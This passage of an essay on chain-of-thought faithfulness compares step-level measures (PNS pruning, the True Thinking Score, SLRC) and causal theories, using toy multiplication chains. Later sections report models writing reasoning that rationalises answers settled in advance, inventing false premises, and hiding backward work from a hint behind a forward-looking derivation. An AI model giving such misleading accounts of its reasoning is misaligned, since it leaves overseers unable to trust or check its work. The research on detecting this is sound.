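Even when the first step was enough, it may not have contributed anything. Zhai and colleagues always kept at least one step, so they never tested whether the model could answer with none. If it could, the first step might only restate the problem.

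Their comparison with an outside reader, GPT-4o mini, suggests that this happened often. On the harder set of problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking had a redundancy of 91% when it answered from its own prefixes, but 31% when GPT-4o mini answered from them. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style. It may also have been solving the problems without writing, which GPT-4o mini was less able to do. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-R1 (69% versus 58%).

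Taking the *smallest* sufficient prefix also exaggerates redundancy, because one lucky forced answer is enough to set k* too low, just as one was enough for a case to count as harmful overthinking.

A prefix can be sufficient even if the end of the chain is too. When Zhai and colleagues gave a judge model only the last 5% of each chain from QwQ-32B, it recovered the correct answer every time, though the closing steps probably stated the answer in most cases. If the prefix and the end can each produce the answer, neither is necessary while the other remains.

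### Going back to the question

The argument for requiring faithful reasoning to be sufficient is that a reader who checks only the steps will miss anything else that contributed to the answer. *Outcome Rewards* similarly argues that vague reasoning may strongly affect a model's answer, but an outsider who can't get from the reasoning to the answer can't check how the model solved the problem. The strictest form of the requirement allows the question to influence the answer only through the reasoning. Wang and colleagues include this in their definition of perfect faithfulness, which requires a model to reason stepwise.

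The strict form of sufficiency would penalise models for correcting mistakes in their written steps. If a written step miscopies a 3 from the question as a 7, a good model goes back to the question, as a good student would. A perfectly stepwise model would carry the 7 through to a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues similarly argue that a model with good reason to be confident in its first answer may do better to return to it than to continue reasoning from a mistake.

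Wang and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. Their networks learned to rely on the question when the written steps were less reliable than the question. When errors were equally common in both, the networks learned to compare them, because using both gave the best predictions.

The reader can also see the question, so nothing is lost if the steps leave out a number that it states. This answers the strict requirement, but the model should still write down what it did with the number. Writing "wait, the problem says 3" records a correction, whereas silently working out 17 × 24 again leaves no record, even though the reader can see both numbers.

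A more reasonable requirement is that the reasoning supplies the inferences, while the facts may come from the question. This is hard to test. Good reasoning can fail the test when the researcher hides the question, because it did not repeat every fact. But if the researcher shows the question, a strong reader may solve the problem without using the reasoning.

Training can avoid the difficulty by making the model answer without seeing the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to write reasoning of limited length and then answer from that reasoning alone, so any information the answer takes from the question has to pass through the text. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1% during training, and across tasks these models scored on average only about 3 to 4 points below versions that could still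 see the question. Corrupting the reasoning also harmed their answers more than it harmed those of the other versions, as expected if their answers depend on it. However, such a model can't look back at the question when it answers, so it can't detect a copying error such as a 3 written as a 7.

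## Necessity and sufficiency of single steps

A model that needs written reasoning to answer correctly may not need every line. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 68" and "this is a little less than 17 × 25 = 425, so it looks right", and then answers 408. Removing all three lines might make the model fail even if the third made no difference. A reader checking the reasoning would want to know which lines the answer depended on.

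Researchers have used at least three methods to combine a step's necessity and sufficiency into one score. One method estimates the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for each step to shorten the chain. Another averages a step's effect in two contexts, and a third removes each step and also shows it alone. The scores can differ completely, even for chains of two lines.

### Pruning steps by PNS

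Yu and colleagues want reasoning chains that lead to the correct answer and contain no unnecessary steps. To test one step of a chain S, they keep the steps before it, replace it with a wrong step, and have a model write the rest again, which gives a new chain S′. The step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that S leads to the correct answer and S′ does not.

As with whole chains, the two success rates usually give only a range for PNS. Yu and colleagues offer two ways to get a single number. The first is to assume monotonicity, which here means that a wrong step never leads to a correct answer when the original chain would have led to an incorrect one. PNS is then the difference between the two success rates. The assumption could fail if the wrong step prompts the model to recheck its work and find an earlier mistake.

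The second way requires the full chain to succeed every time. In that case,

PNS = 1 − P(correct | altered chain).

When the model always answers 408 with its steps unaltered, as in the earlier examples, there is no need to decide which runs to pair. If 3 of 10 altered chains still reach 408, the step's PNS is 0.7. The Tian–Pearl bounds both equal this value, since the lower bound is 1 − 0.3 and the upper bound is the smaller of 1 and 0.7. The longer formulas for the bounds in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), which also use data collected without intervention, cannot give a different value.

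*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives a formula that also covers chains that sometimes fail. If the outcome is random even when all its causes are fixed, and there are no hidden variables, PNS is the success rate with the cause times the failure rate without it. A chain that succeeds 90% of the time before the change and 30% after it would have a PNS of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The formula uses the independent pairing described earlier, and it agrees with Yu and colleagues' result when the success rate with the cause is 1.

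When the full chain always succeeds, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) equals the probability of necessity (PN), because every step in the chain meets the sufficiency condition. PNS then ranks the steps by necessity alone.

Yu and colleagues also try to prove that a chain always succeeds if and only if its PS is 1. But a PS of 1 does not guarantee success, as the 100-question example showed. They avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that a correct chain also produces the right answer whenever the alternative would have.

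The pruning algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Take a question, its known answer, a chain of reasoning and a threshold for PNS.
2. Check whether the chain leads to the known answer. If it does, set PS to 1. If it does not, set PS to 0 and add the missing steps before pruning.
3. Choose a step, keep everything before it, and replace it with a different step.
4. Generate several rollouts from there and compare their final answers with the known one.
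5. Estimate the step's PNS as 1 minus the share of rollouts that reach the known answer.
6. Keep the step if the estimate reaches the threshold, and delete it otherwise.
7. Repeat for the other steps and return those that remain.

With a threshold of 0.5, the remark about 425 would probably be removed, because the model would reach 408 whatever replaced it. If "17 × 4 = 58" replaced the second line and only one rollout in ten still reached 408, the second line's PNS would be 0.9 and it would be kept.

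The formulas assume that the replacement step is wrong, but in practice it may be correct. One of Yu and colleagues' prompts requires only that the next step differ in meaning from the step under test. A model that had to replace "17 × 4 = 68" could write "17 × 25 = 425", subtract 17 and still reach 408. The original step would then get a low PNS because the model had another way to reach the answer, even if it relied on that step in the original run.

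In one set of runs on the GSM8K word problems, pruning cut the average chain from 356 tokens to 59, and accuracy rose from 93.3% to 97.9%. On harder problems from the AIME competition, pruning cut the average chain from 158 steps to 68 in one setting with DeepSeek models, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 92.6%.

These gains in accuracy do not show that a model would do better on new questions. The algorithm checks every rollout against the known answer, so it can favour chains that happen to reach it. Yu and colleagues' training experiments avoid this problem, because they test the models on questions for which no such checking takes place. They trained small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned chains and compared them with control versions whose training chains had not gone through causal selection. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the results were:

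| Questions | Version | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Original | 21.4 | 37.6% |
| | Control | 27.9 | 43.2% |
| | Trained on pruned chains | 10.3 | 47.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Original | 77.2 | 76.4% |
| | Control | 54.7 | 81.6% |
| | Trained on pruned chains | 33.1 | 78.2% |

The pruned chains made the model's reasoning much shorter on both sets. Their effect on accuracy is less clear, since the control version also improved and did better on MATH-500.

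The method suits its purpose of finding short chains that lead to correct answers, but it is less useful for judging faithfulness. It can't score the steps behind a wrong answer, because it treats the known answer as the outcome. Also, a 59-token chain that leads to the right answer is a new text, so it shows what would have been enough but doesn't show which of the original 356 tokens the model used.

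### The True Thinking Score

A step that works as a backup can look unnecessary if it is tested only with the earlier steps intact. Suppose a model calculates 408 and then checks it by a second method. Changing the check will not change the answer, because the first calculation still supports it. But if the first calculation had been wrong, the check might have corrected it.

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them. Zhao and colleagues object that Yu and colleagues' method covers only the first case. Yu and colleagues also have a model write the later steps again, while Zhao and colleagues drop them and force an answer immediately.

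They record the probability that this forced answer matches the one the model gave after its full reasoning, whether or not that was correct. To alter a step, they add or subtract 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. If the step under test contains no numbers, they delete it. With invented probabilities for the model that checks its work:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
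| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The True Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|E₁| + |E₀|),

where E₁ is the effect with the earlier steps intact and E₀ the effect with them altered. Here it is ½ (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305. Because the formula ignores the sign, a mistaken step that pulls the model away from its final answer can score as highly as a helpful one. This is deliberate, since Zhao and colleagues want to know how much the model uses a step, whether it helps or not.

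E₁ is described as a measure of necessity and E₀ as a measure of sufficiency, but neither is the probability of necessity (PN) or the probability of sufficiency (PS). If an effect is positive, it is the lower bound on the step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) in that context. PS can be much larger than E₀. If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.95 when the earlier steps contain errors, E₀ is only 0.05, but the step would correct at least half of the cases where the model would otherwise fail. So E₀ is small whenever the model can usually reach its answer from the question alone.

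Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has almost no effect on the answer, which they define as a TTS of 0.005 or less. In the May 2026 version of the paper, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps on the MATH problems for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. In one example, a model was finding the side of an octagon cut from a square. It calculated 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.14, wrote that it would work this out more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of the second calculation had a TTS below 0.005.

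A few steps had large effects. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved AIME problems, its steps had an average TTS of about 0.03, but 6.4% of them scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

The estimated share of decorative steps is probably too high, because forced answers may not reflect what an early step contributes to later ones. At the tenth step of a 200-step solution, both effects may be close to zero even if the next 190 steps build on it. This may be partly why Zhao and colleagues found higher average scores towards the end of the reasoning. They acknowledge that the method can miss some of the ways a step affects an answer.

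Their pruning experiments suggest that the score still picks out important steps. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy on MATH. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own chains with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On MATH, its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, not the 66% the paper reports.

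Zhao and colleagues also looked for signs of the score in the model's internal states. They calculated the average difference between the states at steps with very high scores and those at steps that scored zero, then added this difference to the states at altered steps that the model had previously ignored. On MATH, this turned 49.8% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.0% for a random change of the same size. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is using a step. The evidence was weaker for a version of Llama 3.1, where the figures were 14.0% and 5.0%.

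A similar comparison supports testing each step in both contexts. In one test, the resulting change flipped 10.0% of answers when the researchers selected steps by E₁ alone and 38.0% when they used both effects.

### Removing each step and showing it alone

To calculate TTS, a researcher needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers, which companies do not always provide. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, propose a test that needs only the answers themselves. For a chain of n steps, they remove each step in turn and ask for an answer from the others. They then show each step without the others and ask again. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that yield the original answer alone. They combine the two as

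SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

where SLRC stands for "Step-Level Reasoning Capacity". If removing two of six steps changes the answer, and one of the six is enough alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28. *ICE* (2026) had already sketched the same product, using random groups containing a fifth of the steps.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks for less than $150. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. Some of the results were:

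| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 88% | 2% | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | less than 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | less than 0.01 |

One review read "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote several reasoning steps about the emphasis, the critical tone and the likely bad experience. It answered "negative" whichever step the researchers removed, and also when they showed it any one of the steps alone.

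Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models depend on their steps mainly when developers trained them to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Necessity was 11% on film reviews and 4% on GSM8K for DeepSeek's general-purpose V3.2, compared with 40% and 91% for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it was 0.1% and 9%, compared with 88% on both tasks for o4-mini.

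The figures for o4-mini are doubtful. The question stays visible in these tests, so o4-mini could still read the film review, and there were only two possible answers. Random guessing would recover its original answer half the time, but o4-mini did so only 2% of the time. A capable model is unlikely to read "very, very slow", see a step calling this a criticism, and decide that the review was positive. More likely, many replies contained no answer that the scoring could recognise, which could happen if the model used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning before it answered.

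High necessity can also come from guessing. If a model guesses among four options, removing a step will change its answer about 75% of the time, and a single step will yield the original answer about 25% of the time. This gives an SLRC of 0.56, much higher than MiniMax-M2.5's on film reviews. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 35.6% accurate when it sorted news articles into four topics. Its necessity was 75.8% and its sufficiency 24.7%, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

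DeepSeek's R1 sorted 80.4% of the articles correctly on the same task, so it cannot have been guessing. But it changed its answer in 83.1% of the removal tests, more often than a guesser would, which again suggests a problem with the replies or the scoring. Basu and Chakraborty found one such problem in their program, which had misread Claude's answers about news topics. When they corrected it, Claude's accuracy rose from 27% to 86% and its necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%. The low necessity of several accurate models is therefore better supported than the high necessity of the reasoning models.

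### A chain that matters although no step does

Basu and Chakraborty also compared each model's accuracy with and without reasoning. They used this gain, together with step necessity, to define three modes:

| Mode | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Step necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | More than 20 points | More than 20% |
| Scaffolding | More than 20 points | 20% or less |
| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20% or less |

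In the scaffolding mode, the model needs to write a chain of reasoning but can lose any one step of it. On GSM8K, reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy by 94 points, yet removing a step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The chain was necessary for most of the correct answers, but a test of single steps would have classed it as useless. The 94-point figure deserves some caution, since it implies that a large recent model gets almost no school word problems right when it answers directly.

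The three modes leave out a fourth combination, in which reasoning adds little accuracy but removing steps often changes the answer. A model might judge film reviews well without reasoning, yet still follow its reasoning closely when it does reason. Lanham and colleagues found this pattern for whole chains on LogiQA.

The thresholds also make the classification sensitive to prompt wording. For one model, a different prompt raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, just above the 20% line, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The model wrote different and less accurate reasoning, and some of its answers were less stable, so the higher necessity probably doesn't mean that it reasoned more faithfully.

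Basu and Chakraborty support their score with a theorem, which equates necessity with the average size of the steps' causal effects. It has two assumptions:

- The model always gives the same answer to the same text.
- Removing a step is a valid intervention, meaning that the model treats what is left as a genuine chain of reasoning.

If both assumptions hold, the theorem nearly restates the definition. When answers are not random, each effect is either 0 or 1, so counting changed answers is the same as averaging the effects. Greedy decoding largely satisfies the first assumption, so the theorem's usefulness depends on the second, which is doubtful here.

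The difficulty is that the tests put the question and the remaining steps into a new prompt. Jia and Mu avoid this design because a model that receives the question again in a separate turn can work out the answer from scratch. If GPT-5.4 rereads the film review, its answer will stay the same whichever step is removed, whether or not it used that step the first time. Basu and Chakraborty reply that shuffling the steps gives consistent results. But the shuffled prompt still contains the question, so the model could again work out the answer from scratch.

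The evidence linking the SLRC score to a practical ability is inconclusive. Across 11 models, those with higher scores tended to be better at spotting an arithmetic error planted in their reasoning, but the correlation was only 0.44 and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

### Two toy chains

The scores differ most clearly on imaginary chains simple enough to calculate by hand. Take a model that can't multiply 17 by 24 without written help. In the first chain, it writes the same result twice:

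- 17 × 24 = 408
- 24 × 17 = 408

It answers 408 if at least one of these lines is present and correct. In the other chain, it writes two partial products:

- 17 × 20 = 340
- 17 × 4 = 68

It answers 408 only if both lines are present and correct. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer, and two errors never cancel out.

SLRC gives the duplicate chain the lowest possible score. Removing either line leaves the other, so necessity is 0. Each line is enough alone, so sufficiency is 1, and the score is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. The partial products get the highest possible score. Removing either one makes the model fail, so necessity is 1, and neither is enough alone, so sufficiency is 0. The score is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

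TTS averages E₁ and E₀, and the last line scores 0.5 in both chains for opposite reasons. In the duplicate chain, changing the last line has no effect when the first line is correct, so E₁ is 0. When the first line is wrong, the answer depends entirely on the last line, so E₀ is 1. In the chain of partial products, changing "17 × 4 = 68" makes the model fail when "17 × 20 = 340" is correct, so E₁ is 1. When the first line is wrong, the model fails whatever the last line contains, so E₀ is 0.

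Nothing comes before the first lines, so their intact and altered contexts are identical. The model answers correctly when forced to answer right after "17 × 24 = 408" and fails if that line is wrong, so the line scores 1. When forced to answer right after "17 × 20 = 340", the model fails whether or not the line is correct, because it has only one of the two numbers it needs to add. That line therefore scores 0, even though it is necessary for the answer.

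Suppose that when the researcher changes one line, the model still writes the other line as before. Each duplicate then has a PNS of 0, and each partial product has a PNS of 1.

| Score | Duplicate lines | Partial products |
|---|---|---|
| PNS of each line (Yu and colleagues) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| TTS of each line (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| SLRC of the chain (Basu and Chakraborty) | 0 | 1 |

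The lines of the duplicate chain have a mean TTS of 0.75, and those of the partial-products chain have a mean of 0.25. TTS therefore ranks the two chains in the opposite order from SLRC.

The PNS figures for the duplicate lines also show a danger in pruning. A researcher who tested both lines against the original chain would find each one unnecessary and delete both, leaving the model unable to answer. Retesting the second line after deleting the first prevents this error, because the second line's PNS is then 1 and the researcher would keep it.

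### Should a step's sufficiency count for it or against it?

TTS and SLRC conflict because sufficiency raises TTS and lowers SLRC. A step that can produce the answer without correct support from earlier steps gets a higher TTS because it can influence the model. The same ability lowers SLRC because Basu and Chakraborty argue that a model that reasons through its steps should have to combine them, which it isn't doing if any one step is enough.

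Both views are reasonable, but they answer different questions. The sufficiency of the line "24 × 17 = 408" counts in the line's favour if the question is whether the model can use it, but against the chain if the question is whether the answer was built up from several lines, since the duplicate lines clearly don't build on each other. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, which treats such steps as shortcuts, is closer to the second view.

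But a sufficient step is not always a shortcut. In a difficult proof, one step may contain the idea that makes the rest routine, and a strong model could finish from that step alone. SLRC would count this against the chain, even though a reader would most want to see that step.

SLRC falls as sufficiency rises, but an earlier version of Basu and Chakraborty's paper treated high sufficiency as a sign of faithfulness. That version sorted models into categories and reserved the label "Truly Faithful" for those with necessity above 30% and sufficiency above 50%. MiniMax-M2.5 met both conditions on film reviews, with 37.1% necessity and 60.7% sufficiency, but its SLRC is only 0.15.

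A more basic problem is that SLRC can't distinguish duplicate steps from steps that the model ignores. A third model might give the product of 17 and 24 without using anything it writes. Removing a line would never change its answer, and it would answer 408 when shown any line alone, even "17 is a prime number". Its necessity would be 0, its sufficiency 1 and its SLRC 0, the same as for the duplicate chain, even though the model in that case relied on the written text for its answer.

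The confusion arises because this measure of sufficiency is a success rate and doesn't include a comparison with the model's performance without the step. TTS does, so every step that the third model ignores scores 0, while the last duplicate line scores 0.5. PS would also separate the cases. Each duplicate line has a PS of 1 compared with no reasoning, but PS is undefined for the model that already knows the product, because there are no failures to correct.

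Reporting E₁ and E₀ separately would keep information that TTS loses by averaging them. For the last line, (E₁, E₀) is (0, 1) in the duplicate chain, (1, 0) in the chain of partial products, and (0, 0) when the written steps don't affect the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the two effects often differ greatly for the same step in real chains, so a middling TTS could mean either that the answer needed the step or that the step was only an unneeded backup.

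## Overdetermined and preempted reasoning

The model that wrote both "17 × 24 = 408" and "24 × 17 = 408" would still have answered 408 if only one of them had been missing. So neither line passes the *but-for test*, the rule that C caused E only if E would not have happened without C. Courts use this test, and the probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a cause passes it. But if neither line caused the answer, it is hard to see what did, because this model can't multiply 17 by 24 without written help.

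The but-for test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit it together, the breakage is *overdetermined*, because each throw was enough to break it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw *preempts* Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test. Philosophers have tried to repair the test, with more success for preemption than for overdetermination.

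### Chains of dependence

In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) distinguished causation from dependence. One event *depends* on another if it would not have occurred without the other, which is the but-for test. Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, because one event also causes another if a chain of dependences leads from the first to the second.

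Suppose a model recalls 408 from memory only when it finds no usable products in its text. It has written 340 and 68, so it adds them to get 408. The addition depends on the written lines, and the answer depends on the addition, because the lines would still have prevented the recall if the addition had failed. The lines therefore caused the answer through the addition, even though the model would have answered 408 without them. No such chain of dependence leads from the unused memory to the answer.

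If recall starts whenever the addition fails, the chain breaks because the answer doesn't depend on the addition, even though the model got 408 by adding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later proposed a fairly radical revision in response to doubts about preemption. However, *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999) argues that the debate over how to respond to preemption is premature.

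Counting chains of dependence as causation also yields causes that few people would accept. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Now suppose a model writes "17 × 4 = 58", then "wait, that should be 68", and answers 408. The correction depended on the mistake and the answer depended on the correction, so the same definition would count the mistake as a cause of the right answer.

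Lewis set cases of overdetermination aside in a footnote, calling them "useless as test cases" because he had no firm opinion about whether either factor is a cause.

### Parts of sufficient conditions

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, started from a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. Mackie called it an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In a simplified form, the effect occurs exactly when

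(A and X) or Y,

where A is the short circuit, X is everything else that it needed, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start. To say that A caused the effect usually implies that A and X were present and that Y was absent.

For the answer 408, A could be the two written products, X the model's ability to add them, and Y its successful recall of 408. The written products then caused the answer if the model could add them and did not also recall 408.

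The requirement that Y be absent handles preemption. Mackie discusses a man whose condition at 4:00 guarantees a stroke at 4:55 and death at 5:00, but who has an unrelated heart attack at 4:50 and dies at 5:00. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, the conditions for death by stroke were never complete, and the heart attack caused his death. A stored product that the model never retrieves is like the stroke that never happened. *Mackie Remixed* (2007) argues that this is the best treatment of preemption, although it proposes revising Mackie's account dramatically to solve other problems.

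If the model both adds and recalls, Y is present, so the lines don't meet the definition. In Mackie's example, a firing squad kills a man with two simultaneous bullets through the heart. Neither bullet meets the definition, though "one bullet or the other" does. Mackie accepted this result because people hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death. He thought the ordinary concept of a cause leaves such cases open, so we are free to adopt a rule that counts both as causes.

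### Holding facts at their actual values

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. A researcher first describes the situation with variables and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Then X caused the outcome if three conditions hold:

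1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, held at their actual values, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The set in the second condition can be empty, in which case the condition is the but-for test. Anything that passes the but-for test is therefore still a cause.

When Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock never hits the bottle. The test for Suzy's throw holds that fact fixed and removes her throw. Neither rock then hits the bottle, so it survives, and her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw does not, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed variables to be set to values they did not actually have, such as Billy not throwing, and so needed extra conditions to exclude false causes.

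The definition also handles the example with the corrected mistake better than Lewis's chains do. If the model had not written "17 × 4 = 58", it would still have answered 408 whichever other facts were held fixed, so the mistake is not a cause of the right answer. The correction is a cause, because without it the mistake would have led the model to answer 398.

PN, PS and PNS have no equivalent of holding a fact fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented bank that checks men's credit and rejects women without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because she would still have been rejected as a man with bad credit or as a woman with good credit. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if that fact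 is held fixed, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender was the cause. Her credit was not, because no fact can be held fixed that would make it change the outcome.

They then add chance to the example. The bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and sometimes makes exceptions. For Alice, PNS is 0.045 for gender and 0.18 for credit. By this measure her credit is the more important cause, although the bank most likely never looked at it.

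Other researchers have repaired the but-for test in related ways. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) removes all the preempted backups from the scenario before applying the test. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, hold facts at their actual values to find which arguments in a network of competing arguments caused a conclusion to be accepted.

### Four ways to reach 408

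Written reasoning can be redundant in several ways. In each of these cases a model writes its lines and answers 408:

- *Both routes.* The model recalls 408 and also adds the products it wrote. Either would have been enough.
- *Backup recall.* The model adds the written products. It would have recalled 408 if they had been missing.
- *Settled first.* The model settles on 408 before it writes anything. The lines report or rationalise that answer, and the model doesn't use them.
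- *Duplicate lines.* The model can't recall the product. It writes the answer in two lines, and either line is enough.

There is some evidence that real models' answers can be overdetermined. Jia and Mu cite a 2024 study in which Dutta and colleagues found that models solved problems through a shortcut and followed the written procedure at the same time. The two pathways merged in the network's later layers.

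*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that models can settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. It studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from a model's internal state, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Changing that state reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning often justified the new decision.

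Cox and colleagues pushed a model towards a wrong answer before it reasoned. In its reasoning, the model sometimes invented false premises to support that answer, and sometimes gave premises that did not lead to it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but tracing its internal calculations showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get the intermediate value 0.8.

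A model that decides on an answer early may still use the reasoning it writes afterward. For example, it could settle on 408, then correctly derive 408 in its written steps, and base its final answer on both the early decision and the derivation.

Applying the definitions means assuming each model's behaviour is fixed and comparing the reasoning with no reasoning. For the duplicate lines, the table gives separate results for removing only one and for removing both.

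| Case | PN | PS | PNS | Success rate with the reasoning inserted | Actual cause of the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1 | Part of a cause |
| Backup recall | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Settled first | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1 | No |
| Duplicate lines, one removed | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1 | Part of a cause |
| Duplicate lines, both removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

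PS is undefined in four rows because it concerns only failures, and the model never fails in those comparisons.

The last column uses Halpern's definition. In the backup recall case, the recall did not run. If we keep it from running and remove the lines, the model cannot reach 408, so the lines caused the answer. When the answer was settled first, the model already had it internally. If we hold that internal answer at its actual value and remove the lines, the model still produces 408. The lines are not even part of a cause, because removing the internal answer alone would make the model fail.

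When both routes run, removing the lines while holding the recall at its actual value again leaves the answer at 408. But here the model fails only if it loses both the lines and the recall, so the two together are a cause and each is part of one. The same is true of the duplicate lines. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in this sense.

So PN, PS, PNS and the success rate are the same whether the reasoning produced the answer, helped produce it, or had no effect on it.

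### What redundancy does to the measures

The same problem affects averages over many questions. Let b be the share of questions that a model gets right either way, h the share it gets right only with reasoning, and n the share it never gets right. If the researcher assigns the reasoning at random, then

- success rate = b + h
- PNS = h
- PN = h / (b + h)
- PS = h / (h + n).

In the 100-question example, with no answers spoiled, b is 0.60, h is 0.30 and n is 0.10. Now add 900 easy questions that the model gets right either way:

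| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PNS | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| PN | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| PS | 0.75 | 0.75 |

As the share of redundant questions grows, PN and PNS fall towards zero and the success rate rises towards 1. PS stays the same because its formula does not include b. It describes only the 40 of the 1,000 questions that the model fails without reasoning.

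The high success rate on the easy questions does not show that the reasoning helped, because the model would also answer correctly after reading any other text that did not mislead it. On these questions, Yu and colleagues' algorithm would give an irrelevant chain the same score as a good one, because it sets PS to 1 whenever a chain leads to the known answer.

The low PN is not evidence that the model ignored its written reasoning either. The model may have used that reasoning on all 960 of the questions it gets right either way, or on none of them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* treats steps as decorative if removing them changes nothing, but concedes that a model's steps would look decorative even if it really reasoned through several redundant pathways.

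### Why editing the text can't settle it

For the 60 questions the model gets right with or without written reasoning, removing the reasoning can't show whether the model used it. Planting an error in the reasoning looks more promising. If "17 × 4 = 68" becomes "17 × 4 = 58" and the model answers 398, it has followed the altered line, which suggests that it followed the original.

But two models can give the same answer after every possible edit and still differ in whether they used the original lines. Suppose one model adds the written products whenever it finds them, and recalls 408 only if it finds none. Another always recalls 408 first and checks it against the written products. It gives the recalled number if they add up to 408, and their sum if they add up to something else.

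| Text before the answer | Model that adds | Model that recalls and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 340 and 68 | 408 | 408 |
| No products | 408 | 408 |
| 340 and 58 | 398 | 398 |
| 350 and 68 | 418 | 418 |

The two models also agree on any other text, since both answer with the sum of the written products, whether that is 408 or another number. Yet with the original lines, one model got its answer from the text and the other got it from memory. Different text could have changed the second model's answer, but the original text did not supply it. The second model is plausible, since Cox and colleagues found that models often form an answer early and change it when the text contradicts it.

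If the model still answers 408 after the edit, the result is just as hard to interpret, since the model may have detected the error rather than ignored its written reasoning. A planted error can still make one explanation more likely than another, but only under assumptions about how the model handles errors.

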